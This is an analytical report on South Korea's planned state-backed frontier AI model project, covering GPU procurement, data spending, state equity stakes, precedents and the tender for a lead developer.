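Power and cooling are harder because a Vera Rubin rack draws more than 200 kilowatts, while an ordinary server rack draws less than 10. Air could still cool the B300, but it cannot remove this much heat from so small a space. Naver will therefore fit direct liquid cooling as standard in the server rooms it builds from 2027, using liquid to carry heat away from the chips. A company with an empty air-cooled room cannot install the new racks there without first changing the cooling.

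At 200 kilowatts each, 139 racks would draw about 28 megawatts. In Japan, the state-backed consortium Noetra plans a 140-megawatt site for 27,500 Rubin GPUs, according to *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure* (James, 2026). At the same power per GPU, Korea's 10,000 GPUs would need about 51 megawatts. The Japanese figure probably includes cooling and spare capacity, so a Korean site would need somewhere between 28 and 51 megawatts.

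In July an industry source told 최 that data centres lacked room for so many new machines and that finding it by 2027 would not be easy. The larger sites will come too late for a start in March. Work on the government's National AI Computing Center began only in the summer of 2026, and LG CNS does not expect to build its 80-megawatt site in Cheonan until the first half of 2028. Nvidia and Foxconn offer a faster option, a container with seven racks and their cooling already assembled inside. Nvidia says this can cut construction from about six months to as little as 14 days, but only on a site that is ready. Twenty containers would hold the whole Korean order, but they would still need tens of megawatts from the grid.

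The ministry might instead divide the chips among several cloud companies, as it did in 2026. That would make it easier to find enough electricity but would partly undo the effort to concentrate the chips. GPUs constantly exchange results during training, and connections between distant buildings are much slower than those inside a rack. A developer with 10,000 GPUs in three cities could run many experiments at once but would find it harder to train one model on all of them.

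### A trillion tokens at 0.8 won each

The project budgets 800 billion won for a planned trillion tokens of data, or 0.8 won per token. At that rate, a book of 100,000 tokens would cost 80,000 won (about $59), several times the usual shop price. The full trillion tokens would fill ten million such books.

The contest obtained data for much less. In August 2026 the ministry published 29 datasets from its first round, totaling about 1.56 trillion tokens, according to 최 (2026), in *과기정통부, '독파모' 학습 데이터 29종 개방⋯1.56조 토큰 규모*. The five teams had made or processed them with state money. If each team spent the planned 2.8 billion won, the average was about 0.009 won per token, and the new data would cost roughly 90 times as much per token. If the contest's entire 44 billion won data budget for 2025 is counted instead, the new data would still cost 28 times as much.

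The comparison shows how much depends on the word "high-quality". Upstage alone supplied a trillion tokens for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns general patterns from a huge body of text. Developers can collect and filter such text cheaply. Other kinds cost more:

- Textbooks, problem sets and recorded lectures. The ministry set aside 8.7 billion won for these in two purchases for the contest, as 강 (2026), in *독자 AI 모델에 87억 규모 '교재' 투입…문제·전공책에 강의영상까지*, reports.
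- Worked solutions that show each step. SK Telecom prepared difficult examples of this kind in mathematics, science and law.
- Records from real workplaces. NC AI used technical documents from manufacturing and recordings of calls to public complaint lines.
- Examples for post-training, in which a developer teaches an already trained model to follow instructions and solve tasks. Upstage made 500,000 of them.

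Experts at a ministry event in August asked the government to invest more in post-training and in a cycle where AI use produces better data, according to 한 (2026), in *[현장] AGI 시대 성큼…전문가들 "데이터·제도·사회 전환 함께 준비해야*. This would be a better use of expensive data than pre-training. Alibaba reported training Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, so another trillion would add less than 3 per cent to a corpus that size. Those tokens could matter far more if they were hard problems with reliable answers.

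Spending the money well in a year will be difficult. The ministry's budget for this kind of data was 30 billion won in 2026 and is about to rise nearly 27-fold, to 92 times what the ministry set aside for the textbooks and lectures. If officials have to reach a trillion tokens quickly, they will be tempted to buy whatever is available in bulk, such as old broadcasts and archives. A target based on how much the data improves a model would be safer than one based on the number of tokens.

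#### Ownership and copyright

The contest required teams to give two public bodies all the data they made with its data budget. The two bodies checked the data for quality, personal information and harmful content, removed anything with a restrictive licence and put the rest online, where Korean companies, researchers and students can download it for free. The ministry does not seem to have said whether the same rule will apply to the frontier project. The project's investors may well want to keep the data private, since a dataset that everyone can use gives their company no advantage.

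The argument for concentration is weakest for data, because any number of developers can train on the same text, while two teams cannot use the same chip at once. The state could give the data to both contest finalists and to universities without any technical loss. Publishers may charge more for a licence that covers many users, but that is a reason to negotiate early, not to buy for one company.

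Korean law does not clearly settle whether developers can train AI on copyrighted work without a licence. The Copyright Act's fair-use clause, Article 35-5, allows uses that neither conflict with the normal exploitation of a work nor unreasonably harm the owner's interests. Courts consider the purpose of the use, the type of work, the amount used and the effect on the work's market. Through 2025 the Act had no separate exception for AI training. In January 2025 the three main terrestrial broadcasters sued Naver, alleging that it had trained its models on their news without permission.

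Buying licences avoids much of this risk, which may explain part of the price. The contracts would have to cover use of the model after training as well as the training. If the developer publishes the weights, foreign companies could build products on a model trained on Korean books, and some publishers will object or ask for more money.

### Researchers and what they know

The budget includes 25 billion won for a new scheme for "generative AI frontier talent". The ministry seems to have published little beyond the scheme's name and cost, so it is unclear whether it will pay salaries, bring people home from abroad or train students. If all of it went to salaries, the money could pay 50 people 500 million won each for one year. By comparison, the contest's third round offers each team 2 billion won a year to recruit researchers from abroad.

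Other programmes are larger. 장 lists 185 billion won for AI-centred universities, which are to increase from 18 to 67, and 54 billion won for outstanding young researchers. These programmes will increase the supply of people in a few years, but they can do little for a project that starts in March 2027 and will have to recruit mostly from existing companies.

The Bank of Korea estimated in late 2025 that about 16 per cent of Korean AI specialists worked abroad. It also found that AI skills raised pay by about 6 per cent in Korea, compared with 25 per cent in the United States. If these estimates are right, the project might attract some of those specialists home, but it would have to pay them far more than Korean employers usually do. The extra pay could come from private investors or from the public chip budget, 1 per cent of which would more than double the talent scheme's funding.

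Researchers' experience may matter more than their number. Motif's small staff, for example, built the highest-scoring Korean model. People who have trained a large model know which settings made a run unstable, which data helped and which promising ideas failed. Little of this appears in technical reports, and companies have commercial reasons to keep it private.

The claim that rivals can pool their knowledge needs more support. The contest's consortia are a limited precedent, because their members mostly contributed different things and did not sell competing language models. By contrast, an alliance of LG, SK Telecom and Naver would require each company to send some of its best engineers to a project that might later take its customers.

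Secondment, in which a company lends staff for a fixed time, could reduce the problem because the engineers would bring what they had learned back to their employer. No company seems to have announced this for the frontier project. An agreement on who may use the finished model and the methods behind it would probably encourage cooperation more than the 25 billion won.

### If the chosen developer fails

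Giving everything to one developer means that a single bad decision about the model's design or data could ruin the effort. A simple calculation shows what the ministry is betting on. Suppose one developer with all the chips has a 50 per cent chance of reaching the target. Two developers with half the chips each, succeeding or failing independently, would have the same chance that at least one succeeds if each had a 29 per cent chance:

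1 − (1 − 0.29)² ≈ 0.50

Concentration is then the better choice only if halving the chips reduces a developer's chance of success from 50 per cent to below 29. The ministry has not shown that it would, though it may. The two developers' chances would also not be fully independent, because late delivery or a power shortage could delay both. A second developer therefore adds less than the formula implies.

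The choice is riskier because early rankings have not predicted later results well. The judges rejected Motif in August 2025, but a year later it had the highest Korean score on the Artificial Analysis index. LG AI Research won the first evaluation in January 2026 by a wide margin, but in August its new model scored lowest among the four teams on that index. By that measure, a government that had backed only LG in January would have had reason to regret it by August. By February 2027 the ministry will have better evidence, from three rounds of results, but no team will have trained on anything close to 10,000 new chips.

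If the developer failed, another could use the chips and data, which account for 99.5 per cent of the three budget lines, provided the contracts allow it. The main losses would be time and some of the chips' value, which falls as newer generations appear. The ministry could limit these losses by releasing the chips in batches and stating beforehand what the developer must achieve to receive the next one.

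### Teams, small firms and universities left out

Companies outside the project may lose their best people, and a team that stops training large models soon falls behind. The two contest finalists have some protection because their support runs to the end of 2027, but the eliminated teams have no such support. If the eliminated teams' engineers join the lead developer, the country keeps their knowledge and the project gains from it. If they go abroad or into other work, concentrating resources on one developer will have weakened the pool of teams that could later replace it.

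Small firms and universities have a more immediate reason to worry. The plan for 10,000 Vera Rubins that 최 reported in July extended a general programme that had supplied more than 30,000 GPUs to public and private users in two years. At the time, the government expected to use the new chips for the free public AI service and government offices as well as Korean models. By October, the same number of chips, at nearly the same price, was part of the investment in one developer. Users who had expected a share may now have to use older machines, some of which the frontier project also plans to borrow.

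They will still have some GPUs to use, because the 9,704 from the 2026 purchase, including 2,016 Vera Rubins, are due to enter service. How much this helps depends on how many the lead developer takes while it waits for its own. Ko Byoung-chul of Keimyung University, who spoke to Kim after the budget vote, wants the government to publish its rules for allocating GPUs early and reserve some for small companies and university laboratories at a price they can afford. Reserving 500 of the 10,000 would lengthen the developer's 90-day run by less than five days.

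In the same article, Kim Kee-eung, who heads the National AI Research Hub, asked the government not to forget young researchers while it tries to catch up. Helping them is also in the project's interest, because the people who will design the next Korean model are now students, and they can learn to train large models only if they have chips to practise on.

### What China's rival laboratories suggest

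China reached its present position through several developers rather than one. In the summer of 2026, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, all had models that scored higher than Korea's best. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI started only in 2023, and a government choosing a single developer that year would probably have picked an established company such as Baidu or Alibaba instead.

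The Chinese laboratories have also shared knowledge without merging. Several publish their models' weights and describe their methods, so competitors can copy what works. Moonshot AI based the design of Kimi K2 closely on DeepSeek-V3, with some changes. Korean teams can learn from each other and from the Chinese laboratories in the same way, although publication does not pass on everything an experienced engineer knows.

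This is good evidence that a country doesn't have to unite its developers to build strong models, but weaker evidence that Korea could copy the arrangement. Chinese laboratories have more private funding and a much larger home market, so several could each pay for enough computing. China could also absorb failures. 01.AI and Baichuan, once among its most prominent start-ups, gave up competing to build the largest general models. In Korea the state would pay for most of the chips, and each additional contestant would leave fewer for the others.

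The ministry does not seem to have publicly considered a middle course between backing one developer and running a crowded contest. It could start with two developers, give each half of the chips as they arrive, and put the remaining resources behind the better one after about six months. The Vera Rubin chips will probably not all be running before late 2027, so most of the disadvantage of waiting would come before either developer could have used all 10,000.

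## State shareholding with private money

The ministry plans to buy shares in the lead developer instead of giving it chips and data as a grant, which is how it supports the teams in the national foundation model contest. As a shareholder, the state would receive part of any profit and could vote on company decisions. But the developer would also need other shareholders willing to invest trillions of won of their own.

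### Grant, loan or shares

| | Grant | Loan | Equity investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the project fails | The state usually gets nothing back | The state collects before the shareholders do | The state and private shareholders divide what remains after debts |
| If it succeeds | The company keeps the profit | The company repays the loan with interest and keeps the rest | Shareholders divide the profit, normally in proportion to their shares |
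| Who decides | The company, within the terms of the grant | The company, within the terms of the loan | Shareholders, through votes and board seats |

Suppose the state puts in 4.7 trillion won, and five years later the company has either failed, leaving assets worth 1 trillion, or become worth 20 trillion. A grant returns only taxes in either case. A loan at 3 per cent simple interest returns 1 trillion won after a failure and about 5.4 trillion after a success. A half share returns 0.5 trillion or 10 trillion.

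Shares are worth most to the state if the project does very well, but they protect it less than a loan would if the project fails. A developer with no product has no income to repay a loan, so the practical choice was between a grant and shares.

### Why the ministry chose shares

The ministry wants to avoid accusations of favouritism. Nam reports that it also wants the returns to reach the public. In addition, it wants private investment to match the scale of the state's.

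Sharing the returns is a fair aim, since taxpayers would carry much of the risk. But the company would first have to make a profit, and officials have not said how it would do so.

The argument about favouritism is weaker, because state shareholding could create a new kind of favouritism. The state would have a financial interest in the developer's success while also buying AI services and setting the rules for the developer's competitors.

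A better argument for shares, which officials have mostly not made, is that investors who can lose their own money have a reason to examine the developer's plan and stop the developer from wasting money. A grant attracts applicants whether or not they believe in the project. Investors provide this check only if they join voluntarily and expect to make money.

### From chip taxes to the developer

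The state's money comes from South Korea's semiconductor boom. The Future Response Fund saves tax revenue above the long-run trend and invests it in fields that need steady funding for years, according to the definition in KDI's *2026년 하반기 경제성장전략* (2026). The government also wants it as a reserve for bad years, as 파이낸셜뉴스's *53 Trillion Won for Youth Housing and Regional Growth* (2026) explains. The money for the frontier project should travel as follows:

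1. The surplus revenue enters the fund's general account.
2. The growth account, one of four accounts for spending, receives part of it.
3. The ministry chooses a developer by tender, and the Korea Development Bank reviews the investment.
4. The state pays the developer and receives shares.

The legal basis is the Act on the Establishment and Operation of the Future Response Fund. Parliament passed an amended version on 2 December by 158 votes to 95 with 9 abstentions, according to 이데일리's *[속보]미래대응기금 설치법, 본회의 통과…찬성 158인* (2026). The vote was much closer than the budget vote the same night.

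The fund will hold 201.5 trillion won, up from the 162.3 trillion proposed in September, mainly because the government is adding surplus revenue from 2026. The growth account has 13.7054 trillion won to spend in 2027 (임, 2026, *201.5조 '미래대응기금' 닻 올렸지만…2029년 초과세수 끊기면 나랏빚 우려*). If all three of the frontier project's budget lines come from this account, they take up about a third of that amount.

이 reported in October that the draft law allowed the growth account to pay grants and subsidies as well as make loans and buy shares. The ministry therefore did not have to choose equity to use the fund.

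#### What parliament changed

Lawmakers had argued since the summer about how freely the government could use the fund. At a hearing on 24 August, the People Power Party said it could become "pocket money" that would let the government avoid parliament's scrutiny. Members of the ruling Democratic Party supported the fund's purpose but wanted parliament to keep its power over the budget. 박 (2026) reports both positions in *100조 미래대응기금 '쌈짓돈' 우려…여야 한목소리 “국회 통제 필요*.

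The final law lets the government change each major spending item by up to 20 per cent without parliament's approval, down from 30 per cent in the original plan. It also lets the government repay state bonds from the fund's spare money. 송 (2026), in *미래대응기금법 국회 본회의 통과...자체 변경 범위 축소·국채 상환 근거 마련*, attributes the repayment provision to an agreement between the parties.

If the frontier investment counts as a major item, the government could raise or lower it by about 0.9 trillion won on its own. The original limit would have allowed a change of 1.4 trillion won. 임 writes that critics still think the government has too much freedom, because the major items run to trillions of won.

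The 6.4 trillion won cut in the fund's planned spending did not necessarily affect the frontier project. Eleven programmes worth 6.9 trillion won moved to the general budget and other funds. The ones 임 names include child allowances, marriage and birth grants, and youth rental housing, and none concerns AI.

#### How long the money will last

The National Assembly Budget Office expects surplus revenue in 2027 and 2028 but none in 2029 or 2030, so the 2027 investment looks safe, while a second one in 2029 would have to compete for money already in the fund. There should be enough, since the planned reserve of 129.2 trillion won is more than 27 times the state's contribution to the project.

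The state's revenue and its investment depend on the same market. If demand for AI falls, chip companies will pay less tax and the state's shares in an AI developer will probably lose value. The fund would then be least able to invest when the developer was most likely to need more money.

#### The bank's review

Officials do not seem to have explained what the Korea Development Bank will test in its financial review or whether the bank can stop the investment. A normal review would cover the company's likely income, the price of its shares and whether the private investors can pay. A project that the government justifies partly on national security grounds might fail such a review and still be worth funding. The ministry should decide beforehand how much loss it would accept for the security benefit, so that the bank does not have to guess.

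The Korea Development Bank may also have a conflict of interest if Upstage bids, because it would be reviewing a company in which its own fund has invested. *국민성장펀드가 찍은 AI 3총사···'서비스' 아닌 '인프라'에 베팅* (유, 2026) reports that the National Growth Fund, a state-led fund with 75 trillion won of public money and 75 trillion of private money, has put 560 billion won into Upstage. The public half of the fund is held at the bank. The bank could address the conflict by publishing its criteria and using outside reviewers.

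It is also unclear from public information who would hold the state's shares. The ministry, the Future Response Fund or the bank could own them. A ministry would be more likely to vote for its policy aims, while a bank would be more likely to vote for financial returns.

### What share 4.7 trillion won would buy

Most reports describe the private contribution as "matching". In the simplest reading, private investors would add another 4.7 trillion won and the state would own half the company.

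At the October audit, Park Jeong-ha put the project's private money at 11 trillion won and the state's share at 5 trillion. 서's report on the hearing also called it a 16 trillion won project. In the reported answers, Bae neither confirmed nor corrected the total.

The table assumes that all the private money buys shares and that every investor pays the same price.

| Case | State money (won) | Private money (won) | State's share |
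|---|---|---|---|
| Equal matching | 4.7 trillion | 4.7 trillion | 50.0% |
| Park's figures | 5 trillion | 11 trillion | 31.3% |
| Budgeted sum beside Park's private figure | 4.7 trillion | 11 trillion | 29.9% |

Rounding 4.7 trillion up to 5 trillion matters here because Korean law draws a line at 30 per cent. The Act on the Management of Public Institutions lets the government designate a company as a public institution in either of two cases:

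- The state holds at least 50 per cent of it.
- The state holds at least 30 per cent and in practice controls its decisions, for example by appointing its executives.

Equal matching would therefore make the company eligible through ownership alone. Under Park's rounded figures, eligibility would depend on who controls the company. With the budgeted sum, the state's share would fall just below both thresholds.

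This may also explain the 11 trillion won. If 4.7 trillion is exactly 30 per cent of a company, the total is 15.67 trillion and private investors supply 10.97 trillion. These figures round to the 16 trillion and 11 trillion in Park's description. Someone may have calculated how much private money would keep the company off the list of public institutions. No official seems to have confirmed this, and the match could be a coincidence.

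The state's holding could also be larger than the table suggests, because the law adds public institutions' shares to the government's. If the National Growth Fund supplied 1 trillion of the 11 trillion won, and half of that came from the fund's public half, that 500 billion won would probably count towards the total and raise the public share from 29.9 to 33.1 per cent. The share would rise much further if most of the private money came as loans. If private investors bought 2 trillion won of shares and lent the other 9 trillion, the state's 4.7 trillion would buy 70 per cent of the company.

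### What the thresholds would mean

The government decides which companies to designate as public institutions, so a state stake of 50 per cent would not automatically make the developer one. A designated company has to publish more about its finances and staff. Depending on its category, it may also have to follow state rules on budgets, hiring and pay, and undergo an annual evaluation of its management.

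Pay would be the biggest difficulty for an AI developer, which has to compete with American companies for researchers. In January 2024 the government took the science ministry's research institutes off the list of public institutions so that they could recruit more freely. It would be odd to put a frontier developer under similar restrictions three years later.

Designation would have advantages for the public. Parliament could question the company's managers directly at its annual audit, and outsiders could see how the company spent trillions of won. Equal matching would bring some of this scrutiny even without designation, because the Board of Audit and Inspection must audit companies in which the state has supplied at least half the capital.

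A smaller share leaves the state with less power. Under Korea's Commercial Act, a merger or a change to a company's articles needs two thirds of the votes cast. The state could block either with 50 per cent of the votes, but not with 29.9 per cent if all the other shareholders voted together. Even with 50 per cent, it could not pass an ordinary decision, which needs more than half the votes, if all the private shareholders opposed it.

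A shareholders' agreement could solve part of this problem by giving the state a veto over a few matters, such as selling the company abroad or moving the model's weights out of Korea. If the state held less than 30 per cent, even strong vetoes would not make the company a public institution under the ownership test. A stake of just under 30 per cent with a few vetoes would probably suit the project better than a 50 per cent stake without them.

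### A new company or an existing one

The special purpose company is still only an option. Ryu told reporters that the idea came up naturally because the state was going to buy shares. The December reports on the budget leave the question open.

A new company would make it simple for the state to buy shares. Every investor could pay the same price, and the money, chips and model would stay separate from the owners' other businesses. If the company failed, shareholders would normally lose only what they had put in. It would also suit a group of companies that do not want to hand their money to a rival.

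A new company would have no engineers, code or experience, so it would have to hire people from its owners and license their technology. Setting up contracts, offices and management would also take time, which is scarce if development is to start in March.

Investing in an existing developer would give the state a working team at once, but also a stake in the developer's other businesses, which for a company like SK Telecom include a mobile network. With a small developer such as Upstage, the state could become the largest owner of a start-up it had meant only to support. The planned 4.7 trillion won is more than eight times what the National Growth Fund put into Upstage.

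A reasonable compromise might be for the winning company to move its model team and code into a new subsidiary, in which the state and other investors would buy shares. This would keep the team together without making the state part-owner of a phone network.

### Hyundai's AI Factory

The closest recent example of shared ownership is HMG AI Factory, a special purpose company that Hyundai Motor Group set up to buy about 20,000 GPUs. It will rent them to Hyundai, Kia and other companies in the group, which want them for self-driving cars and robots. The National Growth Fund's committee approved the financing on 26 November 2026 (도, 2026, *국민성장펀드, 현대차·대한항공 첨단사업 지원⋯총 4.3조 승인*).

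| Source | Shares (won) | Loans (won) | Total (won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Motor Group companies | 224.8 billion | None | 224.8 billion |
| State's Advanced Strategic Industry Fund | 216 billion | 1 trillion | 1.216 trillion |
| Private lenders | None | 763.3 billion | 763.3 billion |
| Total | 440.8 billion | 1.7633 trillion | 2.2041 trillion |

The state fund supplies 55 per cent of the money but holds 49 per cent of the shares, so Hyundai keeps control. The fund's share is also just under the 50 per cent threshold. The deal is good evidence that a large Korean company will accept the state as a big minority shareholder, at least when the company's own businesses will use the result.

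Lenders can provide four fifths of the money because the GPUs have known customers. The Hyundai companies will pay rent whether or not any particular AI project of theirs succeeds. *KB Kookmin Bank to lead $9.45 bil. AI infrastructure financing* (Park, 2026) describes a larger private deal that works the same way. The Canadian investor Brookfield leads a 12.6 trillion won project to supply computing to Naver Cloud. Loans make up about 10.7 trillion won of that, and the lenders rely on the expected long-term revenue.

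The frontier project could copy the Hyundai arrangement by putting its GPUs in a separate company, which would rent them to the model developer. At Hyundai's ratio of shares to loans, 3.85 trillion won of GPUs would need only about 770 billion won in shares and 3.08 trillion won in loans. The state could then keep most of its money for later.

Repaying 3.08 trillion won over five years would require rent of about 616 billion won a year before interest, which would be hard for a developer that is still training its first frontier model and has little to sell. The state could guarantee the rent, but it would then carry nearly all the risk of a nominally private loan. Debt makes more sense for a later expansion, once the model has paying users.

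### The computing centre that nobody bid for

The National AI Computing Center is a less encouraging precedent. In 2025 the science ministry invited companies to join a special purpose company that would build and run a large AI data centre. Public investors were to own 51 per cent and private investors 49 per cent. Two tenders closed in May and June without any bids.

Companies objected to the combination of terms:

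- They would have to run the centre without a majority of the votes.
- The public investors could require them to buy back the public shares.
- The centre would have to use a growing proportion of Korean AI chips, with a target of up to 50 per cent by 2030.
- Future demand for the centre's computing was uncertain.

The buy-back clause was especially damaging because it would have let the state make its private partners buy its shares. The state's investment would have been close to a loan, and the companies would have carried much of the state's risk as well as their own, without having control.

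That September, the ministry cut the public share to less than 30 per cent and dropped the buy-back clause and the requirement for Korean chips. A consortium led by Samsung SDS and including Naver Cloud, Kakao and KT was then the only bidder.

The ministry changed several terms at once, so the effect of the ownership split alone is unclear. Still, equal matching would give the frontier project almost the same split as the failed tenders. The project is also a riskier investment than a data centre, because a model that falls behind may attract very few customers, while a data centre can rent its machines to anyone. If the ministry wants several serious bids, it should expect to give private investors a majority stake.

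### Price, ageing chips and exit

If the state buys into an existing company, someone has to value it. Suppose its owners value their model, staff and code at 2 trillion won, and the state and private investors each add 4.7 trillion. The state would then hold 41 per cent, rather than the 50 per cent it would hold if it and the private investors were the only shareholders. If the assets are worth only half the owners' figure, the state has overpaid and given the owners a hidden grant, while if they are worth twice as much, the owners have a good reason not to sell.

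A model developer is particularly hard to value because a rival's release can make its main product outdated within months. The state could postpone the valuation by lending money that later converts into shares, at a price tied to what private investors pay in the next funding round. It would then depend on that round taking place and on those investors negotiating well.

The state will spend most of its money on GPUs, which lose value whether or not the model succeeds. If 3.85 trillion won of GPUs lose their value evenly over five years, the loss is 770 billion won a year, or about $570 million. At the August price of Upstage's Solar Pro 4, the developer would have to sell roughly 480 trillion output tokens a year to cover that loss, before paying for staff or electricity. Even with ten million daily users, each would have to buy more than a book's worth of text a day, or about 130,000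 tokens.

After two years, the chips would be worth about 2.3 trillion won on the same assumption. If the company failed then with no debts, a state holding half the shares would get 1.15 trillion won, a quarter of its original investment. If the state had kept ownership of the chips, it could take back all 2.3 trillion won of equipment. This favours a mixed arrangement in which the state owns the chips and buys fewer shares to pay for the rest.

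#### Selling the shares

The state can turn a successful investment into public money only by collecting dividends or selling its shares. A fast-growing developer is unlikely to pay dividends for years, since it will need its profits for the next generation of chips. The buyers for the state's shares would usually be the other shareholders, stock market investors or a foreign technology company.

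A foreign buyer might offer the most, but selling to one would defeat the purpose of a sovereign model. The computing centre's experience is a reason not to force the private partners to buy the state's shares. An option to buy them at an agreed price would be more attractive to the partners, though it would limit the public's gain if the company did very well. A stock market listing, with the state keeping its vetoes, fits the project's aims best but may take many years.

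A shareholder with half the shares can receive less than half the profit. In the Daejang-dong property development in the city of Seongnam, a public corporation held just over half of the project company but had agreed to a fixed return. It received about 183 billion won in dividends, while private investors with about 7 per cent of the shares received about 404 billion. The case remains politically charged because President Lee Jae-myung, who denies wrongdoing, was the city's mayor when the project began.

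On 23 October, Park Jeong-ha used this case to attack the frontier project, asking whether it might become an "AI Daejang-dong" and provide jobs for government allies. *박정하 "李정부 프론티어 AI 사업, 3쪽 자료로 예산 4조…AI 대장동 의문* (송, 2026) reports the attack and its headline complaint, that a budget of four trillion won rested on three pages of material. Park presented this as a suspicion, and there are no shareholder terms yet to check it against. The ministry could answer much of it by publishing the rules for dividends and appointments before anyone invests.

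### Foreign investors

Ryu said in October that the ministry had not yet seriously considered whether to allow foreign investment. The more private money the project needs, the harder it will be to avoid the question. A share issue of 11 trillion won would be nearly six times the 1.9 trillion won that the Naver Cloud computing project needs on top of its loans.

Foreign investors could also bring customers and technical knowledge. But the model is meant to protect Korea from foreign decisions, and these investors could gain influence over it or access to its weights. An investor's government might also pressure the company through that investor.

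Limits on voting rights and board seats could reduce these risks. The state could also let foreigners invest in a company that owns only the chips, as with Brookfield's project, and reserve the model company for Korean investors. The model is the riskiest part, however, and it would then have to be funded by a smaller group of investors willing to lose their money.

### Why companies might stay away

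The contest offered companies better terms in one respect, because its teams get chips without giving up shares and keep any profit from their models. In the frontier project, a company would have to raise its share of several trillion won, then divide the result with the state and perhaps with its competitors.

Investors would also gain less if the developer published the model's weights, because competitors that had paid nothing could then run it. The ministry can offer investors other benefits, such as early access to new versions, a right to use the methods in their own products, or guaranteed public orders, but it does not seem to have offered any yet.

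However, matching finance would halve what companies pay to reach a scale that the contest's teams consider necessary. Still, companies can agree that a project is necessary without funding it, and none seems to have publicly committed money to this one.

The sums are large even for Korea's biggest groups. Hyundai's companies are investing 224.8 billion won of equity in their AI Factory, and they control the result and will use it themselves. Private investors would need to put in 21 times as much to match state money equally in the frontier project.

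#### The fear of pressure

If too few companies volunteer, the government may be tempted to pressure them. Park Jeong-ha raised this at the October audit, asking whether collecting 11 trillion won would burden businesses. In the exchange 서 reports, Bae answered the charge of favouritism by pointing to the open tender and promised to consult parliament, but did not address pressure on companies.

The fear has a precedent in 2015 and 2016, when 53 large companies gave 77.4 billion won to two foundations linked to a confidante of President Park Geun-hye. When the Constitutional Court removed Park from office in 2017, it found that the demands for money had violated the companies' property rights and their freedom to run their businesses.

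Unlike those donations, an investment would give the companies shares, and nothing in the public record shows that officials have pressed anyone to join. But a company may find it hard to refuse a ministry that also regulates it. The science ministry, for example, assigns radio spectrum to SK Telecom and KT and distributes GPUs that many AI companies need.

The ministry could make it safer for companies to refuse to invest by leaving all contact with possible investors to the Korea Development Bank and promising that a company's decision will not affect its licences or other support. It could also set a minimum amount of private money and agree to shrink or delay the project if voluntary offers fall short. Without such a minimum, officials will be under pressure to make up any shortfall because they have already announced a March start.

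## Choosing the lead developer by tender

Single companies, consortia and special purpose companies may all apply, according to a ministry statement reported on 6 October by 凤凰网, citing Reuters, and in 财联社's *韩国计划明年启动35亿美元前沿AI模型开发项目* (2026). The government hopes that start-ups, large companies, universities and individual researchers can each play a leading part. The ministry plans to publish the tender notice in December, evaluate the applications and choose a winner in February 2027 at the earliest.

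It does not seem to have published scoring criteria by 3 December, even though the budget vote that 박 reported had removed the procedural obstacle.

### What each kind of bidder would need

The state wants to buy shares, but a consortium usually has none to sell because it is only a contract between companies. A winning consortium would have to set up a joint company or choose one member to receive the money. If one member received it, the others would be helping to build a business that belonged to the state and a competitor, so most groups would probably prefer a joint company. The ministry could save time by accepting a signed agreement to form a joint company and letting the winning consortium register it after selection.

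Universities are unlikely to lead a bid because the winner must attract trillions of won in private money. The Chinese wording may also overstate the ministry's promise. In 안's Korean transcript, Vice Minister Ryu promised start-ups with good technology a fair chance to take part, not a leading role.

For start-ups, when the ministry asks for proof of funding may matter more than any extra points in the scoring. If bidders have to show it when they apply, only a large group, or a start-up backed by one, can lead. If the ministry judges the technical plans first and then gives the winner a few months to find investors, Upstage or Motif Technologies could realistically compete.

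### What officials have said about the criteria

| Question | What officials have said | What bidders do not yet know |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the lead company | One "anchor" company may head a group | Whether it must supply the model, most of the money or both |
| Access for start-ups | They will have a fair chance | Whether they must raise as much private money as a large group |
| Foreign capital | The ministry has not examined it seriously | Whether a bid may include foreign investors |
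| Contest results | The ministry will use them | How much they count, and how it will assess companies without recent results |
| The two finalists | They deserve some consideration | Whether they get extra points, priority or neither |

A company preparing a bid in December cannot finish its financing plan because nothing has been said about which foreign investors, if any, it may approach.

The ministry's choice of a developer for its cybersecurity model suggests what it may reward in this tender. On 3 September it picked a consortium led by Naver Cloud, praising the group's technology, development strategy and broad partnership of companies, universities and research bodies. The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026) reports that the consortium has 32 members.

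Rewarding breadth made sense in that case, because a cybersecurity model needs attack data and users from many organisations. But breadth would be a poor test of a frontier developer. Thirty-two organisations cannot all help decide how to run one large training job, and bidders would have a reason to add partners just for the points.

#### How to use the contest's results

Ryu plans to consider the results of the contest's third evaluation when choosing where to invest, 이 reports. By then LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage will have completed three evaluations. Motif has only its August result, Naver Cloud has only its January result, and Kakao and KT have only their failed applications from 2025. The ministry would have to judge these four on other evidence.

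The contest's overall ranking is also a questionable basis for choosing who should build a frontier model. Motif had strong technology but lost in August because it scored lower on usability, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*. If the ministry used the ranking in the tender, it would be choosing a frontier developer partly on the usability of its current model.

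A fairer method would be to run the same existing tests on every bidder's best current model, whether or not the company was in the contest, so that outsiders could compete on equal terms. The tests would show less about who can manage 10,000 GPUs, so experts would still have to examine each training plan and the team that would carry it out.

Ryu has at least learned from the earlier disputes over scoring. Once the criteria for the contest's third evaluation are final, the ministry wants each company to confirm in writing that it understands them. The ministry could do the same in the tender if it fixes the criteria before applications open.

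### Too little time before the end of February

If the notice appears in the first half of December, the ministry will have ten to twelve weeks to receive bids, evaluate them and finish the bank's review.

The technical evaluation need not take long. The ministry announced Naver Cloud's win eight days after applications for the cybersecurity project closed. It took ten days in August to choose three of the six groups that had applied to run the free public AI service (Nam, 2026, *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public*, 28 August). Both awards were much smaller, though. The cybersecurity project provides up to 256 B200 GPUs for ten months, which would cost about 17 billion won at the contest's rental price, or less than half a per cent of the frontier investment. Neither tender required the state to value a company or negotiate with its other shareholders.

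Bids will also probably be due before the contest's result in mid-February, so LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage would have to write their bids while finishing the models the ministry will judge them on.

The teams would also have to negotiate with potential partners without knowing how strong their position will be. In January each team can present itself as one of the last three in the country. A few weeks later one of them will have lost, and a partner that had promised it a large role might want to renegotiate. The ministry could eliminate a team from the contest and award it 4.7 trillion won later the same month. That might be the right decision if the tender rewards different abilities from the contest, but it would be hard to explain to the public.

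An objection could also delay the contest's final result until March. After the August evaluation, the ministry took 24 days to reject Motif's objection and put off giving its detailed reasons, ZDNet Korea reported on 11 September.

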